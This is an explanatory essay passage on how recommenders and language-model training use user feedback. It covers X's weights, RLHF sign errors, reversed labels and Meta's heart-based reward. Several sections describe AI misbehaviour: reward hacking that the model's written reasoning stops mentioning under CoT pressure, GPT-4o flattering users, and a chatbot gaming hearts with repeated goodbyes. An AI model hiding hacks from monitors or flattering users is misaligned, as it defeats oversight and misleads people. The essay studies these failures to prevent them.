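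The accounts that pressed "Not Interested" watched each cooking video before they rejected it. TikTok thus received both a view and an objection for the same video, and the objection had more influence. The television data couldn't represent this case.

Kaplan and colleagues then repeated the test five times for each of three topics. They also had some accounts go back to watching the topic, while otherwise identical accounts kept objecting to it. They counted a relapse if an account that had gone back received significantly more videos on the topic than its counterpart.

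| Topic | "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not Interested" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button's effect was stronger and lasted longer, though not reliably. The accounts had started watching the videos again, so the videos' return to the feed doesn't mean that TikTok had discarded the objection. Someone who had changed their mind about cooking videos would want the feed to respond, but someone trying to give up betting might watch one betting video in a weak moment and still want the earlier objection to stand. TikTok can't tell from viewing alone which response the person wants.

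Northeastern Global News (2026), the university's own news service, reports the view of Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, that the button doesn't always work as advertised and that users are at the company's mercy. The button did better in the measurements than that suggests. But the accounts rejected every video they recognised as on the topic, and few people would be so persistent, especially since TikTok puts the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press. A user who presses it twice and gives up may reasonably feel that it does nothing. The accounts' persistence may also partly explain why the button looks more effective than YouTube's did in Mozilla's experiment with real users.

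After Fortune used a test account on X to indicate no interest in Elon Musk's posts, X showed the account more of them. This evidence is anecdotal because Fortune tested only one account, and the increase may have been due to chance or to Musk posting more, rather than to the feedback.

### How many replies offset a report

X's published weights show how much objections count relative to other reactions. Dividing the weight of a report by the weight of a reply gives the number of predicted replies that offset one predicted report. For 2023, Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists −369 for a report and −74 for other negative feedback, and *Engagement Weight Calculator* lists 13.5 for a reply. The August 2026 weights in the table come from the design agency Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) and agree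 with the rounded figures in Social Media Today.

| Predicted action | Weight | Replies needed to offset it | Replies needed if the author is a mutual follow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Report, 2023 | −369 | 27.3 | – |
| Other negative feedback, 2023 | −74 | 5.5 | – |
| Report, August 2026 | −234 | 46.8 | 11.7 |
| Mute, August 2026 | −58.8 | 11.8 | 2.9 |
| "Not interested", August 2026 | −43.2 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
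| Block, August 2026 | −31.2 | 6.2 | 1.6 |

The last column applies to original posts by people the viewer follows who also follow the viewer. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X raises the reply weight for these posts by 15, to 20.

In August 2026, a 0.1% chance of a report lowered a post's score by 0.234 points. Offsetting that took a 4.68% chance of a reply on a stranger's post, but only a 1.17% chance on a friend's. Relative to replies, reports therefore counted more than in 2023 on strangers' posts and less on friends' posts. Counting them less on friends' posts seems sensible if friends' replies are mostly friendly, but it also means that a friend's provocative post needs few expected replies to offset the risk of a report.

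A block has a smaller negative weight than "not interested", even though it is the more drastic act. This may be only because blocks are more common, since rarer actions need larger weights.

The ratios change whenever X revises its weights. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) described the first 2023 version as valuing a reply at 27 retweets, twice the ratio in the revised version. Under the December 2026 penalty that Mick reported, offsetting one predicted "not interested" took 2.8 predicted replies to a mutual follow's post, up from 2.2 in August.

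X keeps posts whose points add up to a negative total, but compresses their scores into a narrow band just above zero, so they stay in order and rank below every post whose total wasn't negative. For these posts, a higher chance of a report affects only how they rank against each other.

Because the formula uses each viewer's own predicted reactions, a thousand reports do not directly lower a post's score for anyone else. The reports can still affect other viewers through moderation or when X retrains its models. This scoring method protects authors from organised campaigns, but it also lets people see posts that many others have rejected.

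### Training a recommender not to recommend

Weights in a ranking formula can only reorder posts that an earlier stage has already selected. In *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, Wang, Halpern and colleagues at Google (2023) added dislikes to this earlier stage on a short-form content platform with billions of users. At this stage, a model uses a person's history to pick hundreds of items from a huge collection. Developers usually train such models only to predict what people will respond to positively.

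The usual loss for a liked item is −log(p), where p is again the probability the model gives to the item. For a disliked item, the researchers added

loss = −w · log(1 − p)

where w is a weight that the developer chooses. They call this the "not-to-recommend" loss. If the model gives a disliked item a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 2.3w, and at 0.1 it is about 0.1w, so training pushes the probability down.

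Giving dislikes a negative weight in the ordinary loss would be simpler, but the loss would then have no lower limit, and training could keep reducing it by pushing the item's probability, p, closer to zero. The slope of this loss with respect to p grows as 1/p. When p is one in a million, the slope is a million times the weight, w, so a few disliked items could overwhelm everything else. The slope of the not-to-recommend loss at that point is only about w.

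The researchers compared three ways to use dislikes on the platform's home page. Removing disliked items from the model's input history lowered the dislike rate by 0.84%. Marking them as disliked in the history, without training on them, lowered it by 0.34%, which wasn't statistically significant. Marking them and training with the new loss lowered it by 2.44%.

Two other results make it less likely that dislikes fell because people had stopped bothering to press the button. Repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.60%, and the number of people dismissing items fell by 2.05%, even though the new loss didn't use dismissals. The number of viewers fell by only 0.14%. The improvements are small partly because later stages of the system were already responding to dislikes.

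To measure the model's own response, Wang, Halpern and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations in which an artificial user worked through 50 recommendations. At the last one, the user either just watched for a long time or also pressed "dislike" afterwards. Without any dislike data, the model's next recommendations were the same in both cases. With dislikes marked in the history, the share of similar items was about 23% lower after a dislike. When the new loss was added to train the model on dislikes as well, the share was 61% lower with similarity measured by content and 64% lower with it measured by creator.

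In a separate test, the researchers used skipped items as negative examples in the platform's full-screen feed. A measure of overall enjoyment rose by 0.40%, and the number of people active for at least an hour a day rose by 0.61%. Skips are far more common than dislikes but are a less certain sign of negative feedback, and developers can use the weight w to make them count less.

### When a discarded penalty acts as a reward

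Discarding negative records can do more harm if the model's own actions determine which records are discarded. Suppose a coding assistant given a hard task can either attempt it, succeeding 3 times in 10, or issue a malformed command, which always fails. A success earns +1 and a failure should earn −1, but the developer's software can't process malformed commands, so it discards those records.

The average reward for an attempt is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4, so training makes attempts less likely. The training data includes no malformed commands, so training never penalizes them. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering the probability of an attempt raises the probability of a malformed command. The model ends up choosing the malformed command, which always fails, more often than the attempt, which succeeds 30% of the time.

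Whether this happens depends on the baseline, a number that developers often subtract from each reward so that training responds to how much better or worse a result was than expected. For a simple policy with one adjustable score for each action, the average effect of an update is

change in log-odds of the malformed command = −2η · q(1 − q) · (m − b)

where q is the probability of an attempt, m is its average reward, b is the baseline and η is the size of the training step. The log-odds are the logarithm of the command's probability divided by the attempt's. If the developer kept the malformed commands and gave them an average reward of n, the baseline would cancel out and n would take the place of b. Discarding a record therefore has the same average effect as giving it a reward equal to the baseline.

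In the table, both actions start at 50%, the step size is 1, and the model is assumed to average +0.2 across all its tasks.

| How the developer treats malformed commands | Baseline | Probability of a malformed command after one average update |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keeps them and scores them −1 | Any | 43% |
| Discards them, no baseline | 0 | 55% |
| Discards them, baseline averaged over tasks | +0.2 | 57% |
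| Discards them, baseline computed for this task | −0.4 | 50% |

Without a baseline, training makes the malformed command more likely on any task where attempts fail more than half the time. If the baseline is an average over tasks, the command becomes more likely on tasks where attempts do worse than that average, and less likely on easier ones. A model that can recognise hard tasks could therefore learn to issue malformed commands only on those. Something similar happened with discarded tool calls at Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant.

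The argument fails if the developer computes a separate baseline for each task from the attempts that remain. In ten attempts with a baseline of −0.4, the three successes each count as +1.4 and the seven failures as −0.6. The totals of +4.2 and −4.2 cancel, so the malformed command neither gains nor loses on average, whereas a recorded penalty would have cut its probability to 43%.

Human feedback can go missing in the same way. Suppose a company trains a chatbot only on answers that users rate, and the chatbot's serious attempts at difficult questions average a score of −0.4. If a long, evasive answer makes people close the window without rating it, that answer becomes more likely under the same conditions as the malformed command. The company shouldn't score every unrated answer −1, since most silent users may be satisfied.

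## Reversed labels and misunderstood approval in training from human feedback

Training on paid annotators' comparisons avoids much of this uncertainty, because the developer asks which answer is better and gets a reply every time. But code still has to turn the reply into a reward, and a sign error can make it reward the answer the annotator rejected. Even with the correct sign, a developer can misunderstand what the annotator was approving of.

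### A sign error in OpenAI's code

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a literal reversal in OpenAI's early work on RLHF. The researchers were training the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. Labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and chose the most positive and happy one. They had instructions to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The method normally worked well. After training on 5,000 such choices, the model wrote continuations that labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time.

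While reorganising their code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it had to continue. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

The error occurred in the update, the last of the five stages between a person's reaction and a change in the model, and the labellers had done nothing wrong. Better labels would probably have made the result worse, because if the reward model had detected explicit text more reliably, the reversed training would have reinforced it more consistently.

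Reversing a reward usually produces gibberish because of the KL penalty. For a single answer, training normally maximises r − k, where r is the reward model's score and k is the penalty for drifting from the original model. Reversing the sign of the whole expression gives −r + k. Training then favours text that people dislike and that the original model would never have written, and most text of the second kind isn't English. Drift is harmful even with the correct reward. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write positive text without the penalty, it produced phrases such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

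According to Ziegler and colleagues, the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Their description suggests that the two reversals of k cancelled out, leaving −r − k, so drifting from natural language was still penalised while the reward favoured the worst-rated text.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the original model writes a certain cheerful continuation 1 time in 10 and a certain explicit one 1 time in 1,000, with rewards of 1 and −3. Under the reversed reward, the best policy multiplies each probability by exp(−r/β), where r is the original reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.5, the explicit continuation goes from 100 times less likely than the cheerful one to about 30 times more likely. A string of gibberish with a reward of −3 gets the same boost, but if its original probability was one in a trillion, it is still a billion times less likely than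 the explicit text.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeller stop training, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line. That would probably have worked here, because anyone who saw the output would have known that something was wrong. A reversal that affects only some of the labels is much harder to notice.

### Reversed labels that pass the tests

Suppose a company collects 10,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, 500 of them in Spanish. Annotators using the Spanish labelling page are instructed to mark the worse answer, but the company's code records every marked answer as the better one. All 500 Spanish labels, 5% of the total, are therefore reversed. The company trains a reward model on most of the comparisons and keeps the rest for testing it.

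In the simplest case, a reward model learns its labels perfectly, including any that are wrong. The table compares the company's model with one trained on corrected labels.

| Labels used in training | Company's own test | Test with correct labels | Spanish part of the correct test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spanish labels reversed | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| All labels correct | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The faulty model gets a perfect score on the company's own test, which contains the same mistake. The corrected model scores five points lower, so a company that relied on this test would keep the faulty model.

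Real reward models are less accurate, which makes the fault even harder to see. If models agree with 75% of new labels of the kind they learned from, in every language, the faulty model still scores 75% on the company's test. On the correct test, it scores 75% in other languages and 25% in Spanish, which averages 72.5%. A developer could easily attribute the 2.5-point drop to chance, which often moves the score by a point or two in a test of 1,000 comparisons.

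Suppose the chatbot gives the better of two answers half the time before training, and the reward model scores them 1 point apart. With a KL penalty of τ = 0.5, training would make the chatbot give the better answer 88% of the time in other languages but only 12% of the time in Spanish.

Methods that tolerate random reversals don't solve this problem. The correction that Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed replaces the ordinary training loss for a pair of answers with

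corrected loss = [(1 − e) · L(as recorded) − e · L(swapped)] / (1 − 2e)

Here e is the rate of reversal, L(as recorded) is the ordinary loss for the pair, and L(swapped) is the loss with the two answers exchanged. If every label is equally likely to be reversed, the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on correct labels.

In the example, the company might estimate that e is 0.05 and apply the correction to all the labels. But every Spanish label is reversed, so there are no correct Spanish labels to cancel out the errors. When the reward model scores the two Spanish answers equally, the corrected loss pushes their scores apart in the wrong direction about 11% harder than the ordinary loss would. Once the scores are 3 points apart in that direction, it pushes more than twice as hard as the ordinary loss.

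The same formula works if the company knows where the errors are. If e is 1 for Spanish pairs and 0 for all others, the formula reduces to L(swapped) for the Spanish pairs, which switches their answers back. The company can't make this correction from the overall error rate alone.

### How often annotators disagree

The number of wrong preference labels is hard to estimate because people can reasonably prefer different answers. Ziegler and colleagues measured how often two people chose the same option from four. They labelled a sample themselves and compared their choices with those of the paid labellers.

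| Who made the two choices | Cheerful continuations | Summaries of Reddit posts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected from random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

Even the researchers, who had designed the tasks, disagreed with each other almost four times in ten. All four options came from the same model and some were probably about equally good, so these figures aren't error rates. Disagreement over two equally good summaries does little harm. Labellers also had to weigh different faults against each other, such as an inaccuracy in one summary and a missing main point in another.

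Averaging more labels would reduce the noise, but Ziegler and colleagues thought it would often be better to ask labellers a clearer question. A labeller could describe what is wrong with a summary or suggest a correction. Labellers who disagree about which fault matters most may still agree that each fault is real.

A reversal is harder to recognise when reviewers often disagree with the labels, because a disagreement then gives them no particular reason to suspect the code. But a reviewer should disagree with reversed labels more often than with random ones. If labellers had marked the worst of the four continuations instead of the best, their agreement with the researchers would probably have fallen below the 25% expected by chance.

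Scale AI, the company that supplied the labellers, mixed in comparisons on which several trusted people had already agreed, and removed workers who did badly on them. This can identify workers who have misunderstood the task, but not errors in code that runs after the labels arrive. In experiments where labelling and training ran at the same time, the reward model might also have learned from a poor worker's labels before Scale AI identified the worker.

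### Pressure on a model's written reasoning

Developers can also penalize the wrong thing. Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. Penalizing the content of this reasoning can teach a model to stop mentioning its hacks while still using them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was hacking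 less.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen fourfold, from about 11 to 46. The number mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

A small example shows how training could produce this result. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the tests 40% of the time, a hack always passes, and passing earns 1 point. The developer subtracts 0.8 points whenever the model's reasoning mentions a hack. A hack mentioned in the reasoning then earns 0.2 points, less than the 0.4 an honest attempt earns on average, as the developer intended. But an unmentioned hack still earns the full point, so training favours it over both. Because the penalty applies only when the reasoning mentions the hack, in practice it discourages mentioning hacks more than it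 discourages hacking.

Google used a small run that wasn't part of any production model. In a comparable run where the process that assigned rewards no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. So the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model's silence about hacks, though two runs aren't enough to establish how large the effect would be elsewhere.

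OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes training in which the programs that scored a model's work were mistakenly given access to its reasoning. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough training pressure on the reasoning would make it less useful for monitoring. A grader with access to the reasoning may give it little weight in the score, so the pressure was probably weaker than in a run that directly penalised mentions of hacking.

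Anthropic made the same mistake in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models, according to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, speculates in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that a person who read 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have noticed. If 8% of the examples contain reasoning that shouldn't be there, the chance that none of the 100 does is about 0.02%.

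### Approval of copied summaries

Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 labels for each task. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts. The researchers found this worrying because the model had copied 98% of the sentences in its news summaries and 71% of those in its Reddit summaries word for word from the source.

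The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The labels did teach the model something valuable. The researchers judged 29 of its 30 news summaries and 26 of its 30 Reddit summaries to be free of unsupported statements, compared with 19 and 8 for a model trained on summaries written by people.

But accuracy alone doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied text to good summaries by people. Labellers can quickly check whether a sentence appears in the article, and some may have used this as a shortcut. Labellers even preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summary, by 60% to 40% for news and 55% to 45% for Reddit. Their approval was genuine, and the system recorded it with the correct sign. The researchers wanted approval to indicate a good summary, but labellers may often have given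 it because the text was easy to verify.

### The GPT-4o update

Approval is harder to interpret when it comes from ordinary users, who follow no instructions about what to reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this contributed to a bad update of GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

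OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. For this update it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and added more recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

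Adding a reward based on predicted user ratings can have this effect even if every rating is sincere. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the predicted ratings make up a share w of the total reward, training favours the honest answer when w is below one third and the flattering one when w is above it.

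Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. The A/B tests compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. None of these tests specifically measured sycophancy. The A/B tests also relied partly on the same kind of rating as the new reward, so whatever that reward had taught the model was likely to score well in them. The company with reversed Spanish labels had a similar problem, although OpenAI's ratings had the correct sign.

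The warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new OpenAI model before its release. Some of them thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when A/B tests look good.

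This account is good evidence of how the tests failed, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report results from removing only the ratings. It also said that user feedback remains valuable and that the company was responsible for interpreting it correctly.

### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

Meta ran a more controlled test of training on users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that people can add by pressing and holding a message from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose it because it is clearly positive and because Meta collects enough hearts to train on, although only about 0.1% of messages receive one.

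The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would get a heart. Messages with a heart counted as 1 and the rest as 0. They included extra examples with hearts to raise their share of the data from 0.1% to 10%. The other 900,000 examples had no heart, which in most cases probably meant only that the person hadn't bothered to react.

Suppose users are satisfied with 80% of messages and only satisfied users give hearts. Of every 1,000 messages, one gets a heart, and 799 of the other 999 also satisfied the user. A message without a heart is therefore only about 0.02 percentage points less likely to have satisfied the user than the average message. On these assumptions, about 720,000 of the zeros in Meta's data would belong to messages that people were happy with.

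Even with the zeros, messages would be in the right order if satisfied users gave hearts equally often to every kind of message, because the messages that satisfied the most users would still get the most hearts. But people give hearts much more often to some kinds of message than to others. If a correct answer about taxes satisfies 95% of users and 0.05% of those give it a heart, it gets a heart from 0.0475% of all users. If a warm goodbye satisfies 80% and 0.25% of those give it a heart, it gets one from 0.2% of all users, about four times as many.

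Han and colleagues saw this with refusals. People seldom give a heart to a chatbot that declines a request, even when it should, so the reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Removing such examples with a simple safety filter helped only slightly. The researchers left the examples in and used a separate safety reward to offset the effect. The heart-based reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones.

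They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts. Each version answered at least a million requests from randomly assigned users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hearts per 10,000 messages | 10.0 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
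| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The largest weight raised the number of hearts by 28%, with an uncertainty range of about 19% to 37%. This is fewer than three extra hearts per 10,000 messages, but the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller weight raised hearts by 9.7%, with a range of about 1% to 19%. The helpfulness score fell as the weight on hearts rose.

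The chatbot became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks, and learned to end conversations with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". In the data, people often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. One high-scoring response to a user's greeting said hello, said it had been nice chatting, and wished the user a wonderful day. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user typed nonsense. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the ordinary one.

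A user who reacts to a goodbye with a heart may be thanking the assistant for help it gave five messages earlier. The reward model credits the goodbye, so training produces more goodbyes. Meta gave the same reason for not training its AI characters directly on predictions of a thumbs-up.

The goodbyes probably account for only a small part of the extra hearts. With the largest weight, about 208 more messages in every 10,000 contained "bye". If each had twice the average chance of a heart, they would add about 0.2 hearts, out of a total increase of 2.8. Most of the rest may have come from the warmer tone, since hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The warmth may have been a real improvement for people who came for company, but someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet would probably have cared more about the fall in helpfulness.

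### What the hearts predicted

Han and colleagues had good reasons to think hearts were a useful signal. They compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up ratings went with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down ratings with 7% lower odds. The researchers adjusted for factors including how many requests people had made and how often they had generated images.

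These are correlations between people, and they don't show that more hearts would make anyone come back. Someone who already likes chatbots may both give hearts and return. The most heavily trained version also raised the share of messages with hearts by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return at the rate the correlation suggests, that increase would raise their odds of returning by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues didn't report whether users of the three versions came back at different rates.

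The reward model predicted hearts themselves very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during A/B tests. Han and colleagues suggest using it, together with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to block new versions that users would like less. By itself it would mostly measure how positive a chatbot sounds, so a version with the "bye" habit would pass easily.

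They also tested whether a reward model can learn from individual answers marked 1 or 0 instead of from pairs of answers to the same request. They took an existing set of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair at random, and marked it 1 if annotators had chosen it and 0 if they had rejected it. Accuracy on new comparisons was only 3% lower than with the full pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples. This is encouraging for companies that only have ratings of individual answers. But each zero in this experiment stood for an answer that an annotator had read and rejected, so the result doesn't show that training would work as well if zeros stood for missing feedback.

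### Making use of a thumbs-down

OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful after the GPT-4o update, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Meta's data supports this, since people who gave more thumbs-down ratings on their first day were less likely to return. A thumbs-down is also much better evidence of dissatisfaction than a missing heart, because the user has to notice something and decide to object.

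A thumbs-down still doesn't identify what is wrong with a response. Users may give one to a false answer, a correct refusal or honest criticism of a business plan, and some users praise a model for breaking its rules. If training lowers the probability of every response that gets a thumbs-down, it will discourage honest criticism along with false answers.

Han and colleagues suggest limiting this kind of damage by counting hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness, instead of giving hearts a fixed weight. Saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello would then earn no reward, while a friendly farewell at the end of a conversation still could. To stop flattery, the developer would also have to require accuracy, because a flattering answer can look helpful.

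A developer can also ask the user to explain a thumbs-down, much as Ziegler and colleagues proposed asking labellers to describe what was wrong with a summary. If the user comments "this is the wrong year", the developer can check the year and correct it, but a comment such as "you should have agreed with me" is a reason to leave the answer as it was.

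## Recognising complaints and corrections in conversation logs

If a log keeps the text of users' replies, a developer can use a language model to separate complaints from praise, instead of counting replies or measuring how long people talk. But the model can misclassify a message, and even a correctly classified complaint may be a poor guide to how the chatbot should answer other people.

### Four kinds of complaint and one of praise

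*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts users' reactions into five categories, which later researchers adopted. One of the paper's three researchers read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models, and removed those that were offensive or not in English. Feedback appeared in 77 of the remaining 223 conversations, with 101 pieces in total. The examples in the table apply the categories to the sales figures.

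| Category | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---:|
| Rephrasing | "Show me the sales figures for the year 2024" | 37 |
| Error pointed out, with a correction | "No, I wanted 2024 and this is 2023" | 18 |
| Error pointed out, without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure these are for 2024?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

A rephrased request looks like an ordinary one unless the reader also sees the previous request. A request for clarification is the mildest complaint, since the answer may be right but incomplete. Users rarely praise a chatbot, probably because praise, unlike correction, doesn't help them get what they want.

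People very often complain when they work with coding agents, programs that write and change software on request. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers and used a language model to sort the developers' objections into corrections, rejections and failure reports. Users of Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, objected in one of these ways after about 46% of their prompts. Yet a language model that rated whole sessions gave 87.5% of them a success score of at least 50 out of 100.

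A complaint is therefore evidence against the answer before it, but much weaker evidence against the whole session. If every follow-up had an independent 46% chance of being a complaint, 95% of sessions with five follow-ups would contain at least one. A developer who counted those sessions as failures would have only the other 5% to use as examples of success.

### How well people and models recognise feedback

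In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many people were testing the models, and WildChat, where people used a free version of ChatGPT for everyday tasks. Two of the researchers both labelled about half the conversations independently to check how well they agreed.

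Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. If each person marks 30% of messages as feedback, they will agree on 58% by chance, and a kappa of 0.70 means they agree on about 87%. Liu and colleagues also gave the full conversations, with instructions and examples, to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

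| Question about each message | Agreement between people (kappa) | GPT-4o-mini's accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Does it contain feedback? | 0.70 | 41.6% |
| Is it positive, negative or neither? | 0.74 | 55.4% |
| Which of the five categories, if any? | 0.60 | 49.0% |

On the first question, 61.1% of the messages GPT-4o-mini flagged contained feedback (its precision), and it found 35.9% of all the feedback (its recall). For every 100 pieces of feedback, it would find about 36 and wrongly flag about 23 other messages.

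The three accuracies aren't comparable. A model that correctly classifies a message as positive, negative or neither has also correctly determined whether it contains feedback. The first figure should therefore be at least as high as the second if both came from the same messages and answers. The counts behind the first figure also imply that 67% of the cases contained feedback, so always answering "yes" would have been more accurate than the model.

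The wording of the instructions also matters. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the first question was only 31.5% with the instructions that Don-Yehiya and colleagues wrote in 2024. They had used a different model, Mixtral, which flagged 134 passages in their annotated conversations. Of these, 58 matched the human annotations, for a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. Some of the mistakes were debatable. For example, after a chatbot explained in general terms how it worked, a user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, while the human annotator labelled it a new question.

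### Newer models and unspoken dissatisfaction

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so its results are a poor guide to what current models can do. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a larger and newer OpenAI model, to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. The model labelled 82% of them neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The researchers checked 200 by hand and found that most of the negative and positive labels were right. But a random sample of 200 would contain only about two messages labelled positive, too few to establish how often the model applies that label wrongly.

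Newer models do much worse when they have to detect whether the user was actually dissatisfied. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 824 messages from 107 English conversations with ChatGPT, in which the users themselves had marked the answers that disappointed them. The model had to identify the messages that came straight after a disappointing answer.

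Saito and colleagues scored how well models detect messages that follow a disappointing answer, using the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly a model's average precision as it flags more messages. Random guessing would score 17.8%, the share of messages that followed a disappointing answer, and perfect detection would score 100%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when given only the user's message, and about 20% when also given the preceding answer. Saito and colleagues suggest that the model misclassified ordinary changes of subject as dissatisfaction.

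A much smaller model, trained for the task, scored hardly better using the user's message (33%) than using only the chatbot's answer (32%). The dataset was small, and messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and test data, which may have inflated the trained model's scores.

Many of the dissatisfied users wrote nothing that looks like a complaint. One asked for an Instagram profile for a shop selling Apple Watches, got a long one and replied "SHORTER". Another asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then for "5 more". Conversely, a Japanese user told ChatGPT that it had the wrong information about a television programme, which a reader would probably have labelled a complaint, but the user hadn't marked the answer as disappointing.

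Information about a user's past ratings and preferences somewhat improves a language model's ability to identify answers that the user disliked. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* tested whether models could identify answers that users had rated 3 or lower out of 5. The models were given the conversation up to that answer, but not the user's reply. General-purpose judges had F1 scores between 0.17 and 0.30 (F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are). A judge that was also given a summary of the user's earlier ratings and preferences reached 0.37.

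A correction can also follow a change of mind. Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, describe a user who wants a trip for his wife and children and later asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. They tested how well 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, classify messages as normal, as an explicit revision or as an unannounced conflict like this one. On average, the models recognised 25% of the unannounced conflicts, and the best recognised 53%. If this user later complains that the plan doesn't suit children, a model that missed the conflict could classify the complaint as evidence of a chatbot error, even though the chatbot followed his instructions.

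### Complaints mistaken for praise

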